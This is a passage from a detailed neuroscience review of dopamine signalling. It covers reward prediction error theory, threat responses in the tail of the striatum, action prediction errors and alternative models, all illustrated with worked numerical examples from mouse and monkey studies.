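There are now at least five ways to derive a dopamine ramp from a prediction error: squared distance, forgetting, an unseen decision to act, uncertainty and a second value system. Critics reasonably ask what result would count against the theory.

A modeller who may choose any states and any values can fit any single dopamine recording as a prediction error, whether it shows a ramp, a plateau or a zigzag. Rearranging the formula for the error gives V(old) = r + γV(new) − δ, so the modeller can start from the reward and work backwards to find values that fit the recording perfectly. Suppose γ is 0.9, the value at the goal is 1, and dopamine measured 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 over the last three steps. The values before those steps must then have been 0.21, 0.34 and 0.60. If dopamine had been flat at 0.2 throughout, they would have been 0.19, 0.43 and 0.70.

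The theory becomes testable when something other than the recording being explained fixes the values. In the teleportation experiment, the ramp gave the values 0.21, 0.34 and 0.60, so a jump from the first place to the third had to produce an error of 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.21 = 0.33, with nothing left to adjust. Neither a value signal nor an error signal with the wrong values would have produced the extra peak. In the experiments with uncertain and intermediate rewards, the structure of the task fixed the states before anyone looked at the dopamine, so the results could have contradicted the theory.

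The explanations of why ramps persist are weaker, because each adds a mechanism that the ramp itself suggested, and their distinctive predictions have barely been tested. The dual-process preprint does at least make a clear prediction, that silencing the pathway from frontal cortex to the VTA should abolish ramps. The more careful defenders of the prediction error account take roughly the position of Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), who say in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* that a suitably modified prediction error can explain ramps, but that other findings seem to need fundamentally different explanations.

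*Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) challenges an assumption that is older than belief states. During a silent delay between a cue and a reward, nothing changes except the time, so temporal-difference models assume that the cue sets off a chain of brain states, one for each moment, to give each moment its own value. Because the animal does not know in advance which cue will matter, every sight, sound and smell would need its own chain, ready before any learning and long enough for any possible delay. The same cells would also have to fire at the same point in the chain day after day. Cone and colleagues consider this implausible for a noisy brain with a limited number of cells.

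A single shared network might do the timing for all cues. In one simulation, such a network received three stimuli in different orders, and only stimulus C predicted a reward, one second later. The network's activity after C depended on what had come before it, so "one second after C" was a different state each time. One could train the network to ignore the other stimuli, but that requires knowing that C predicts the reward, which is what the animal is trying to learn.

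In their alternative, FLEX (Flexibly Learned Errors in Expected Reward), the animal learns its representation of time. Dopamine in this model resembles a prediction error but is not identical to one. As evidence, they cite recordings from the striatum and hippocampus in which cells that mark out the interval after a cue generally appear only after training. If the experimenter lengthens the interval, the cells stretch or rearrange their activity to fill it.

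They also propose a test that does not depend on the details of the states. Without discounting, the errors on a trial should add up to the same total throughout training, as in the earlier worked example, whereas with discounting the total should shrink steadily. Cone and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 96 dopamine neurons that Luke Coddington and Joshua Dudman had published in 2018. They found that the total response differed significantly from its initial level at some stages of training, in a way they consider inconsistent with the theory. However, each neuron contributed a single recording period, so the reanalysis compares different cells at different stages and does not follow the same cells as they learned.

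The theory also predicts that the error moves gradually backwards from the reward to the cue, but this prediction has been less useful. Some laboratories have seen this moving bump, and others have not. Cone and colleagues acknowledge that the bump's absence does not refute the theory, because a version of the algorithm with a longer memory for recent states produces no visible bump. Critics of hidden states worry about the same flexibility.

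Under both FLEX and the 2023 networks, the brain has to learn its states, but the proposed ways of learning them differ. Cone and colleagues accept that networks trained by powerful methods can learn complex tasks without ready-made states, but reject those methods as biologically implausible. If they are right about time, the textbook account's fourth claim, that the brain predicts forward from each state, is incomplete, because some other process must first build usable states to predict from.

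### Rewards that change choices without dopamine

Hidden states help to defend the idea that dopamine is an error, but they weaken the idea that dopamine makes an animal change its choices. Suppose a mouse knows that one of two ports gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and that they sometimes swap. It doesn't know which port is currently the good one, so it gives port A a probability of 0.5. A reward at A raises that probability to 0.8, and the mouse should go back to A. An unrewarded visit to A then lowers it to 0.5 again. The mouse's choices change after every outcome, but it still values the good port at 0.8 and the bad one at 0.2. No synapse that stores a value has to change, so no teaching signal is needed.

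Marta Blanco-Pozo, Thomas Akam and Mark Walton tested this in a 2024 Nature Neuroscience paper. Their mice chose left or right, and each choice usually led to one of two further ports and occasionally to the other. Those ports gave rewards with different probabilities, which reversed from time to time. To do well, a mouse had to work out which port was currently more likely to give a reward and make the choice that usually led there.

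In this task, dopamine behaved like a prediction error based on inferred values. An outcome at one of the second ports also changed the dopamine response to the other port, as expected if the mouse knew that when one was good the other was bad. Dopamine also carried information about the recent rate of reward and movement. The outcome of a trial strongly affected both dopamine and the mouse's next choice.

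The researchers then used light to activate or inhibit the dopamine neurons at the moment of the outcome. If dopamine were responsible for the effect of rewards on choice, activating the neurons should have made the mice more likely to repeat a choice, and inhibiting the neurons should have made them less likely to. Neither affected later choices.

They reproduced this with a model in which a recurrent network, representing cortex, learned to track the hidden state by predicting the next observation. A second part, representing the basal ganglia, learned values and actions from dopamine-like errors. After long training, a reward influenced the next choice by changing the cortical network's estimate of the hidden state, whereas an artificial error at the same moment changed the stored values only slightly. Dopamine was necessary for learning what to do in each state but largely irrelevant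 to recognising the current state.

The result seems to conflict with Hamid and colleagues' finding that brief stimulation at the side port made rats repeat their choice. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In Hamid's task, the reward probabilities on the left and right were separate, so a reward on one side gave no information about the other, and the rats had less to infer. A lack of effect is also weaker evidence than an effect, since the light may have changed dopamine in too few cells, or by too little, to matter. But natural rewards strongly influenced these mice, and if that influence had worked mainly through dopamine, raising and lowering the neurons' activity should have had some effect.

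## Threat and novelty signals in the tail of the striatum

Some dopamine neurons fire more in response to a puff of air in the face, although the textbook account predicts that they will fire less because the puff is worse than expected. In mice, many of these neurons project to the tail of the striatum. This pathway is a good test of the textbook claims that every target receives the same signal and that the signal is only about value.

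### Neurons that respond to good and bad events

Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that had learned which cues came before a drink and which came before an air puff to the face. Some neurons fired more after the drink cue and less after the puff cue, as the reward prediction error account predicts. A larger number fired more after both cues, and these were mostly towards the outer side of the substantia nigra.

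These neurons are usually interpreted as signalling motivational salience, meaning how much an event matters, whether it is good or bad. If a drink is worth +1 and a puff −1, both have a salience of 1. A salience signal could help a monkey react quickly to anything important, but it could not steer the monkey towards the drink and away from the puff. Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2010), in *Dopamine in motivational control*, therefore proposed several types of dopamine neuron, each with its own brain network and role in motivation.

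Schultz defended the prediction error account in 2016 by dividing the dopamine response into two components. For roughly the first tenth of a second, the neurons respond to how intense a stimulus is, before the brain has identified it. The later component mainly reflects the stimulus's value and is the prediction error. An air puff is sudden and noisy as well as unpleasant, so it could briefly excite the neurons for reasons unrelated to motivation.

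Bitter liquid is a useful comparison because it is unpleasant without being intense. Experimenters measured how unpleasant air puffs and bad-tasting liquids were by how much juice monkeys would give up to avoid them. The early dopamine response followed the intensity of the stimulus, and the later response followed its value. This explains much of the evidence for salience in monkeys well, but it doesn't explain neurons found in mice whose whole response depends on intensity and which don't respond to rewards.

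In 2021, Munir Gunes Kutlu and colleagues made a bolder claim for salience. Dudhabhate and Costa list it among the alternatives to the prediction error account. Kutlu's group measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the pathway where the textbook account works best, while mice learned about pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. Dopamine release matched how salient the mice found the events in every task, but it matched a reward prediction error in only some.

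Naoshige Uchida's laboratory got different results nearby. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019), in *Multiple Dopamine Systems*, report that air puffs, bitter tastes and missing rewards all reduced activity in the dopamine axons of the ventral striatum, and that neutral tones had little effect. One group measured dopamine release and the other measured calcium in the axons, and release can change without a change in firing. The exact location may matter too. *Dopaminergic circuits underlying associative aversive learning*, a 2022 review, describes axons in the lower accumbens that are excited by both rewards and unpleasant events. Salience may be the right description there, but the evidence about the core is conflicting.

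### What excites dopamine in the tail

The tail receives visual and auditory information directly from the sensory cortex and the thalamus. The dopamine neurons that project to it also have unusual inputs. Uchida's laboratory sorted dopamine neurons into eight groups by the region they project to, then traced each group's inputs with a rabies virus that spreads from a neuron to the cells that send it signals. The ventral striatum was a major source of input to seven of the groups but sent little to the group that projects to the tail. If the ventral striatum stores the critic's values, as in the standard mapping, the neurons that project to the tail have little direct access to them.

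Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, compared dopamine axons in the ventral striatum and the tail of the striatum while mice learned that odours predicted various outcomes. A new odour produced no response in the ventral striatum until it had been paired with a reward. In the tail, the response was strong the first time a mouse smelled the odour and faded over tens of trials, at a rate that depended on what the odour predicted.

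That experiment also found a response in the tail when water arrived, but the mice were probably reacting to the click of the water valve rather than to the reward. Most of the response disappeared when the researchers later masked the click with another sound.

The table compares three theories with what Watabe-Uchida and Uchida report for each region.

| Event | Reward prediction error | Motivational salience | Physical salience | Ventral striatum | Tail |
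|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More water than usual | Rise | Rise | Little change | Rise | Little change |
| Air puff | Dip | Rise | Rise | Dip | Rise |
| Bitter taste | Dip | Rise | Little change | Dip | No response |
| Loud, harmless tone | No change | No change | Rise | Little response | Rise |

Physical salience, meaning how intense or novel a stimulus is, fits every row for the tail, whereas motivational salience does not fit the rows for bitter taste and extra water. The cell bodies of these neurons responded as their axons did, so local changes in dopamine release do not explain the pattern.

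Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) mapped the boundary between the two patterns in *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*. They recorded dopamine at one site in each of 66 mice while playing tones of 50, 75 and 100 decibels and giving drops of 1, 3 and 10 microlitres of water. Louder tones produced lower dopamine responses towards the front of the striatum and higher ones towards the back. The correlation between a site's position and its response to loudness was 0.74. Sites that responded more strongly to loudness tended to respond less to the amount of water. Water still raised dopamine at most sites, so the division between regions is not perfect.

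### Learning to keep away

In *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018) tested whether dopamine in the tail teaches mice to avoid threats, which a response to air puffs alone does not show. Mice poked their noses into a central port and then went left or right for water. On one side, the researchers also stimulated dopamine axons with light as the water arrived. The mice came to prefer that side when the stimulation was in the ventral striatum, and to avoid it, despite the water, when the stimulation was in the tail.

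The researchers then used a toxin, 6-hydroxydopamine, to kill the dopamine neurons that supply the tail. Normal mice shift away from a side that gives an air puff, a bitter taste or less water. Mice without these neurons no longer shifted away from the air puff, but they still learned to avoid the bitter taste and the smaller drink. Their initial reactions to the stimuli were normal, so they could feel the puff and disliked it, but they had lost the ability to learn from it. A drug that blocks D1 receptors in the tail also impaired learning from air puffs.

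These results are hard to explain by treating a threat as negative reward. A bitter taste and an air puff both lower the value of a choice, so a single value system should learn from both or from neither. *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling* (Siciliano, Mills and Tye, 2018), a commentary on the experiments, describes two axes, one for value and one for threat. The neurons that make up the threat axis are at the outer edge of the substantia nigra, roughly where Matsumoto and Hikosaka found neurons that responded to air puffs in monkeys.

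Novel objects are harder for a mouse to judge, because nothing bad has happened yet. In 2002 Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan suggested that novelty responses could fit the reward account if novelty added a bonus to the prediction error, which should make an animal approach new things. Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, filmed mice moving freely around an unfamiliar object and used machine learning to classify their movements. The mice first approached cautiously, then either began to interact with the object or kept away from it. Dopamine in the tail made them less likely to interact with it, and the size of the dopamine response predicted which mice would be more cautious. In this region the novelty signal therefore has the opposite effect to a reward bonus.

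Akiti and colleagues kept the mathematics of the bonus but applied it to threat. In their model, a new object starts with some predicted threat, and a threat prediction error then corrects it with experience. In a simplified version, a new object has a predicted threat of 0.8 and the learning rate is 0.2. When the object appears, predicted threat jumps from 0 to 0.8, a positive error of 0.8. If the object does no harm, the prediction is too high by 0.8, so it falls by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.64. The next appearance produces an error of 0.64, and after ten harmless encounters the error is about 0.09. A mouse with an initial predicted threat of 0.4 would be bolder throughout. This is ordinary temporal-difference learning, with threat in place of reward and a starting value above zero.

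### Water guarded by a monster

Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues put threat and reward in conflict. Thirsty mice left a dim shelter to drink from a spout 40 centimetres down a long box. On some days a plastic velociraptor mask stood at the far end. The mask never hurt the mice, but when one came within 10 centimetres of the spout, the mask lunged forward with a recorded Godzilla roar of 120 decibels and kept lunging until the mouse returned to the shelter.

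On the first trial every mouse set off the monster, and most fled without drinking. Over the next few trials they increasingly turned back before it moved. Over three days with the monster, they avoided it less and drank more often. Dopamine in the tail rose when the monster lunged but did not respond to water on days without the monster. The neighbouring outer dorsal striatum showed the reverse pattern, though that result comes from only three mice.

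Mice with larger dopamine responses to the monster were more likely to avoid it. The correlation across 19 mice was 0.69, so differences in dopamine accounted for about half of the variation in avoidance. Within the same mouse, dopamine was higher on trials when the mouse fled than on trials when it drank. Both the dopamine response and avoidance decreased over repeated sessions.

Killing the dopamine neurons that supply the tail made mice better at getting water only when the monster was there. The further back in the striatum the damage was, the less the mice avoided the monster, with a correlation of 0.83 across 18 mice. The mice with damage still noticed the monster, because they ran home as fast as the controls did after setting it off. To test the opposite change, the researchers put a drug that slows the clearance of dopamine into the tail and used a small toy dinosaur that mice normally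 ignore. The treated mice avoided it more than untreated mice did. This result is less secure than the damage result, because each group had six mice and the treated mice's avoidance was not significantly higher than on days without the dinosaur.

These dopamine neurons may also release glutamate, so the effect of killing them might have come from the loss of glutamate rather than dopamine. But mice whose dopamine neurons lacked the protein that packages glutamate for release avoided the monster as much as normal mice did, so the loss of dopamine is the more likely cause.

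Killing D1 cells in the tail of the striatum reduced avoidance from the first day. Mice without D2 cells there avoided the monster normally at first but never got better at reaching the water. Elsewhere in the striatum, D1 cells help an animal pursue rewards, but in the tail they help it avoid threats. A burst of dopamine could therefore strengthen D1 connections in both places, but in the tail this would make a mouse retreat rather than approach.

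Separate systems may help an animal to be brave without forgetting that something is dangerous. Suppose water is worth 0.5 and the monster's threat is 0.6. If a mouse gives the threat its full weight, the result is −0.1 and it stays home. If it halves the weight, the result is +0.2 and it goes for the water, while its estimate of the threat remains 0.6. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that D2 cells allow this kind of reweighting, and note that the mice still ran home quickly after they had learned to get the water. But this is weak evidence that the tail keeps the estimate, since mice without dopamine there escaped just as quickly.

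In the theoretical preprint *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, Mahajan and Seymour (2025) also argue for separate learners, partly because rewards could otherwise cancel out what an animal has learned about danger. Their model gives the learners in the tail different starting values, so that some respond to a threat before anything bad has happened. The model is also meant to explain the movement-related signals that other researchers have recorded there.

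### A threat error, salience or orienting

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum could be a threat prediction error, a physical salience signal, or a signal that makes an animal attend and react to something. The recordings alone are not enough to distinguish between these, because new, loud and fast-approaching things are salient, potentially dangerous and worth attending to.

The 2018 stimulation experiment best distinguishes the three interpretations. If dopamine in the tail only marked an event as salient, stimulating it along with water should have made the mice learn more about the water, and so prefer that side. Instead they learned to avoid that side. If dopamine only made a mouse orient, stimulation after the choice should not have affected later choices, but it did. The light itself could have bothered the mice. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found that optogenetic light raised the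 tail's dopamine signal even in mice without the light-sensitive protein, unless they masked it with another light. However, light delivered to the ventral striatum attracted the mice, and killing the neurons had the opposite effect to stimulating them, so an unpleasant flash is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The neurons' activity can still reflect physical salience while the receiving circuit uses it to learn about threats. Treating anything loud, sudden and new as dangerous until proven otherwise is a quick and reasonable rule that doesn't require calculating value. This rule also explains why this system does not treat a bitter taste as a threat.

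It is less certain that the signal is an error. The response to a new odour or a harmless monster fades, as an error should, and its dependence on what the odour predicted also supports an error, but the fading might just be the animal getting used to the stimulus. In a preprint, *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum*, Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) recorded dopamine in both regions during the monster task. In the ventral striatum, it followed how fast a mouse was moving towards its current goal, water or shelter, which fits a temporal-difference error. In the tail, it followed how close the monster was and whether the mouse was facing it, which looks more like a level of threat than a change in it. Recording from a mouse standing still near the monster would help to distinguish these, because a threat level signal should stay high while an error should return to baseline. A dip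 when an expected threat failed to appear would also support an error.

The preprint also suggests that the reward and threat systems are not fully separate. Killing the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum reduced avoidance of the monster about as much as killing those that supply the tail. Running to a shelter means pursuing a goal, so the ventral pathway may help an animal escape even if it does not identify the danger.

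Dopamine in the tail also affects behaviour immediately. Mice without it reached the water on their first trial with the monster, before they could learn about it. Giving these mice a drug that activates D1 receptors restored their avoidance. The reported statistics imply that, on the first trial, all six mice on the higher dose failed to reach the water and all six on no drug reached it. But in the 2018 experiment, damage had not changed first reactions to an air puff. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues suggest that the monster was only a possible threat, so the mice had to judge how dangerous it was, while a puff in the eye requires no judgement.

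They also stimulated dopamine axons in the tail at a strength within the natural range while mice heard a wolf's howl and saw a blue light. D1 cells responded more strongly to the howl and light during stimulation, and their response was still strong on the second day, when it had faded in control mice. Stimulation without a sound or light had no effect. This is an exception to the argument that dopamine at natural strength has little immediate effect, and it comes from a region that has received less attention than the rest of the striatum. In its introduction, *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons*, a 2024 paper, cites experiments in which inhibiting these axons reduced fear responses to sounds.

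Dopamine does not carry the same signal everywhere, and the signals differ in more than strength. The same air puff raises dopamine in the tail of the striatum and lowers it in the ventral striatum, and stimulating the two regions has opposite effects on what mice learn. Gershman and colleagues argue that a suitably generalised prediction error can explain why dopamine responds to sensory features. The threat model is an example of how that might work, but it requires more than one kind of prediction error.

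The claim that dopamine is only about value also fails if value means a single scale, with rewards positive and everything unpleasant negative. Calling threat a second kind of value would save the claim, but it would then rule out little. The claim that dopamine drives learning still holds, because dopamine delivered after a choice changes later choices, though in the tail it also has immediate effects. It is still unclear whether dopamine in the tail drives learning by signalling an error, and the evidence there is thinner than it is for reward in the accumbens.

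## Action prediction errors and the actor-critic reading of the basal ganglia

Mice also need dopamine in the tail of the striatum to learn tasks that involve no threat. Researchers at University College London trained mice to go left or right for water according to the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail tracked the turns the mice made and did not depend on the water. The researchers think the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and the action expected in that situation. If they are right, dopamine can teach an animal simply to repeat its past actions. The actor-critic system has no such signal, because it trains both the actor and the critic with reward prediction errors.

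### Habits without values

Reinforcement learning usually explains a habit as a stored value. Pressing a lever has produced food in the past, so the animal's estimate of the value of pressing is high, and it presses without considering the food. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) proposes instead that each time an animal takes an action in a situation, the link between the two gets stronger, regardless of the outcome. The idea is over a century old, and a book chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues lists William James and Thorndike among its forerunners.

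The 2019 paper presents a computer simulation and no new animal data. The simulation reproduces the standard signs of habit. In outcome devaluation, an experimenter trains an animal to work for a food and then makes the food unattractive, and an animal acting from habit keeps working. In contingency degradation, the food no longer depends on what the animal does, and again the habit persists. The model also accounts for perseveration, the tendency of people and animals to repeat earlier choices in many tasks.

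A stored value also explains some of this, because it stays the same until the animal has new experience of the outcome. After that experience, the two theories make different predictions. Suppose a mouse has learned to turn left for water, and its stored value and habit strength are both 0.89. The water then stops, but the mouse keeps turning left. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value falls to 0.71 after one unrewarded turn and 0.57 after two, while the habit strength rises to 0.91 and then 0.93. Going unrewarded doesn't weaken a value-free habit, so the animal has to do something else for long enough to replace it.

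There is little evidence that people form habits this way. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which volunteers pressed a key for rewards, and some trained for three days. When pressing later made rewards less likely, volunteers who had trained more cut back as much as those who had trained less.

### A sound, a turn and a drop of water

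In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of learning in mice. A mouse began each trial by poking its nose into a central port, which set off half a second of short, overlapping tones. Water was available at one side port if most of the tones were low, and at the other if most were high.

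Silencing the tail of the striatum with a drug made trained mice perform worse, but silencing the inner part of the dorsal striatum did not. Mice that had the tail of the striatum destroyed before training learned more slowly than controls and never became as good. Killing only the dopamine neurons that supply this region had the same effect in nine mice, compared with five controls. These nine mice moved to the side ports as quickly as the controls and took no longer between trials, so sluggishness does not explain their poor learning. Infusing a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many connections between neurons need to change, impaired learning during training but did not affect mice that already knew the task.

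Dopamine in the ventral striatum rose when a mouse received water and dipped when it did not. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain, both on the way to a side port and on the way back, and barely changed at the outcome. It also rose when mice turned while exploring an open box, and bigger turns produced bigger responses. The sounds did not cause the response, since it was the same on trials with no sound, and sounds alone produced no response.

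Two details make the contrast between the regions less clear. Events in the task explained a median of 31 per cent of the dopamine signal in the ventral striatum but only 5.5 per cent in the tail, although idle stretches in the recordings may have lowered these figures. The researchers also excluded eight mice intended for tail recordings because their signals responded to reward. In the six brains they examined, the optical fibre had missed the tail. If either of the other two fibres was in the tail, part of the tail does respond to reward.

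### Separating an action error from movement and value

Dopamine that rises with every turn might just reflect movement. An action prediction error should shrink as the turn becomes predictable. Greenstreet and colleagues write it as:

δₐ = a − A(s)

Here a is 1 for the action the mouse takes, and A(s) is the strength of the link between the sound s and that action. The link then grows by a fraction ε of the error:

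A(s) ← A(s) + εδₐ

Reward appears in neither equation. Suppose ε is 0.2 (most of the paper's simulations used 0.01) and a mouse turns left whenever it hears high tones. The first turn has an error of 1 and raises the strength to 0.2. The second has an error of 0.8 and raises the strength to 0.36. After ten turns the strength is 0.89.

Suppose also that each turn earned a reward of 1 and that the mouse learned the sound's value at the same rate, without discounting. The table shows the errors on the eleventh trial, when the mouse turns left again.

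| Eleventh trial | Action error at the turn | Reward error at the sound | Reward error at the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sound, usual water | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Usual sound, no water | 0.11 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Usual sound, three times the water | 0.11 | 0.89 | 2.11 |
| Unfamiliar sound, usual water | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recordings matched the table. Over training, the tail's response to the turn shrank while the ventral striatum's response to the sound grew. The mice also moved differently as they learned, but the tail's response still declined after the researchers subtracted what speed and turning angle could explain. The response was smaller if the mouse had made the same turn to the same sound the time before. When white noise replaced the familiar tones partway through a session, the tail responded more to the same turn, and the ventral striatum responded less to the noise than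 it had to the tones.

To test whether dopamine in the tail of the striatum signals value, the researchers tripled the water on a tenth of trials and withheld it on another tenth. Dopamine in the tail did not respond to either change. This test is limited because a mouse has already turned by the time it finds out how much water it will get. A stricter test tripled the water at one port for the rest of the session, so the mice came to expect more from that side. Dopamine in the ventral striatum changed as a reward prediction error should, while the tail's response to the turn stayed the same. Models in which dopamine signals movement, novelty or salience each failed to fit at least some of these results.

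Greenstreet and colleagues set negative errors to zero in their equations because dopamine in the tail never dipped at the time of an action. They say this leaves the algorithm's general properties unchanged, but it means that the link between a sound and an action can only get stronger. If a mouse answered one sound with left and right turns equally often, both links would end up with strengths near 1 and there would be almost no error at either turn, although nobody could predict which way the mouse would go. With negative errors included, both strengths would hover around 0.5, and so would the error. Without negative errors, then, the signal reflects how much the mouse has practiced an action rather than how predictable the action is. Recordings from mice that stayed at chance for thousands of trials could show which version matches dopamine in the tail.

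### Teaching a mouse to repeat itself

The researchers then used light to stimulate dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain, while a mouse was at the central port hearing a sound that called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice chose the opposite side more often. They did not favour it on the stimulated trials themselves, so the stimulation seems to have affected learning rather than the turn in progress. Stimulation when the mouse reached a side port had no effect. Mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, and in an open box it did not make them start moving or change how they moved.

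Natural dopamine signals were consistent with the same conclusion. After a larger response in the tail of the striatum, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice, and its next path to the port was more like the last one. These correlations come from only four and six mice, respectively.

The lack of any aversive effect is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that mice avoid a water port where light stimulates the tail of the striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues recorded threat responses in the same mice and the same region as the action signals, and they suggest that two genetically distinct groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two kinds of signal. If so, stimulating all the axons at once would combine two teaching signals, and the result might depend on the task. Nobody has yet shown that stimulating each group separately has a different effect.

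A learner with only this signal could never learn the task. Suppose a mouse hears high tones, which call for a left turn, and happens to turn right. The error is 1, and the link from high tones to a right turn rises to 0.2. The mouse is now slightly more likely to turn right the next time it hears high tones, and another right turn would raise the link to 0.36. Nothing corrects the mistake, because the update is the same whether or not the port gives water. In the simulations, a learner trained only by action errors stayed at chance.

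Greenstreet and colleagues therefore added a standard actor and critic, both trained by reward prediction errors. With an actor learning rate of 0.2, an unrewarded right turn does not change the actor's preference, whereas the first rewarded left turn raises its preference for left by 0.2. Once the mouse usually turns left, the value-free system mostly strengthens left turns. The combined learner did no better than the actor-critic alone at first, but later outperformed it.

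The model predicts that the tail of the striatum should matter little early in training. The researchers silenced either D1 or D2 cells there at various stages, which consistently affected choices only once mice were getting more than 65 per cent of trials right. Mice with damage to the tail fell behind controls at a comparable stage. This is the best evidence that the two systems work together as the model proposes, because if the tail were essential to learning the sounds from the start, silencing or damaging it should have had an effect sooner.

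It doesn't explain why trained mice come to depend on the tail of the striatum. In earlier models, including that of Miller and colleagues, a separate arbiter decides which system controls behaviour. In Greenstreet's model, the actor's weights fade when reward prediction errors are small, so no arbiter is needed. Greenstreet and colleagues cite other studies of the striatum in support, but did not test the fading itself.

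The value-free links are useful to the mouse because they formed while it was pursuing water, so they preserve responses that used to be rewarded without changing every time the rewards do. Monkeys seem to have something similar. Their tail of the caudate nucleus, which corresponds to the tail of the striatum in mice, supports links between objects and responses that last more than 100 days without reward.

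### Dopamine as a learning rate

Greenstreet's model keeps the textbook actor-critic and adds a learner beside it. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) challenges the actor-critic itself, in the pathway where it works best. The researchers filmed the faces and bodies of untrained mice, with their heads held still, as the mice learned that a cue predicted a reward after a short delay. The strength of each mouse's dopamine response to the first rewards correlated with how its behaviour developed, but not with how its dopamine response to the cue developed. In an actor-critic, the cue response should reflect the critic's learned value.

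The researchers therefore modelled the mice as learning a policy directly, meaning a rule for what to do and when, without first learning values. A separate measure of how well the behaviour worked supplies the error, and dopamine sets the learning rate:

change in policy = dopamine × performance error

In the learning-rate model, dopamine multiplies the performance error. If the error is 0.2, a dopamine signal of 0.5 changes the policy by 0.1, and a signal of 1 changes it by 0.2. If the behaviour worked no better or worse than usual, the error is zero and the policy doesn't change, however much dopamine is released. In the textbook equation, dopamine is itself the error, so it determines the direction of learning as well as the speed. Several effects of manipulating dopamine at natural strength fitted the learning-rate model but not value learning.

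Unblocking seems to count against the learning-rate model. Rats learned about a redundant cue when light stimulated their dopamine neurons, although the food was exactly what they expected. If the only error was zero, multiplying it by more dopamine should have left it at zero. Coddington and colleagues could reply that an expected reward gives no reward error but can still leave a performance error, because a rat might still be getting faster or smoother at collecting the pellets. Nobody measured that in the blocking experiments. The learning-rate model is most plausible for the early stages of simple conditioning, where its evidence comes from and where an animal is still working out how to behave around the reward.

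### An error split into features

Lee and colleagues keep the prediction error but drop the assumption that every neuron computes all of it. They wanted to explain why dopamine neurons in the VTA respond to many different things during a complex task but respond similarly to reward. Their model represents the animal's situation as a set of features that each contribute to value, and each neuron computes the error for its own features.

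Suppose a mouse moves along a virtual corridor and sees a tower on its left. Its position contributes 0.5 to value before the step and 0.6 after, and the tower contributes 0 before and 0.2 after. Without discounting, the ordinary reward prediction error is 0.3. A neuron responsible for position would signal 0.1, and one responsible for towers would signal 0.2 and look like a tower detector. When a reward of 1 arrives, each neuron gets an equal share of it, so their responses look similar. *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity* (Daw, Sagiv and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the same preprint, extends this to neurons in the substantia nigra that respond to actions, so some apparent action signals could be parts of a reward prediction error. This is unlikely to explain the signal Greenstreet recorded in the tail, because that signal did not change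 with expected reward.

Animals normally don't learn about a cue X that is added once cue A already predicts the reward. This effect, called blocking, limits how far the brain can split the prediction error among neurons. Suppose the reward is 1 and the predictions from A and X are each learned from a separate neuron, whose error is half of the reward minus its own cue's prediction. Training with A alone brings A's prediction to 0.5. When X is added, the error in its neuron is 0.5 because X's prediction is still 0, so the animal learns about X and blocking fails. If the two errors are instead added together before they change any connection, A's prediction grows to 1 during training, the sum is zero when X appears, and X is blocked. Adding the errors would require some mixing of dopamine from different neurons.

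*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* offers some support for the model. Before any training, dopamine in the inner dorsal striatum of mice responded to pictures on the opposite side, and the strength of the response predicted how well each mouse later learned about that side. Stimulating the dopamine axons when such a picture appeared improved performance. According to the paper, these results fit errors computed from visual features, but the signal could also come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives input from the eyes. An error computed from learned value would be zero for a picture that has never predicted anything, so the feature model needs starting values above zero to explain responses in untrained mice.

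### Dopamine as force

Bakhurin and colleagues argue that dopamine neurons in the VTA adjust how quickly and strongly an animal acts, and do not drive learning. They found that separate groups of neurons fired when a mouse pushed forwards and when it pushed backwards against a force sensor. The neurons behaved this way whether the movement was spontaneous or prompted by a cue, and whether or not the reward was predictable. Differences in force and licking accounted for the changes in firing that others attribute to the size, probability or omission of a reward. Stimulating or inhibiting the neurons immediately changed the force and timing of the mice's movements but did not affect learning.

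Correlations alone cannot show whether dopamine activity reflects force or reward prediction error. A mouse that gets more water than it expected will probably also lunge and lick harder, so force and reward error rise together. Statistically removing everything related to force would then remove the reward error too. The claim that stimulation did not affect learning is stronger evidence, but it conflicts with the unblocking experiments and with results in mice that learned to prefer a place after stimulation too weak to make them move.

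Hennig and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the findings. The temporal-difference algorithm specifies how an animal learns values but not how those values produce actions such as licking or pushing. Researchers usually assume that behaviour reflects the animal's estimate of value. Hennig and colleagues argue that dopamine also drives the response directly. If so, a reward prediction error would produce force as well as learning, and we would expect an error signal to look like Bakhurin's recordings.

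### A circuit that subtracts

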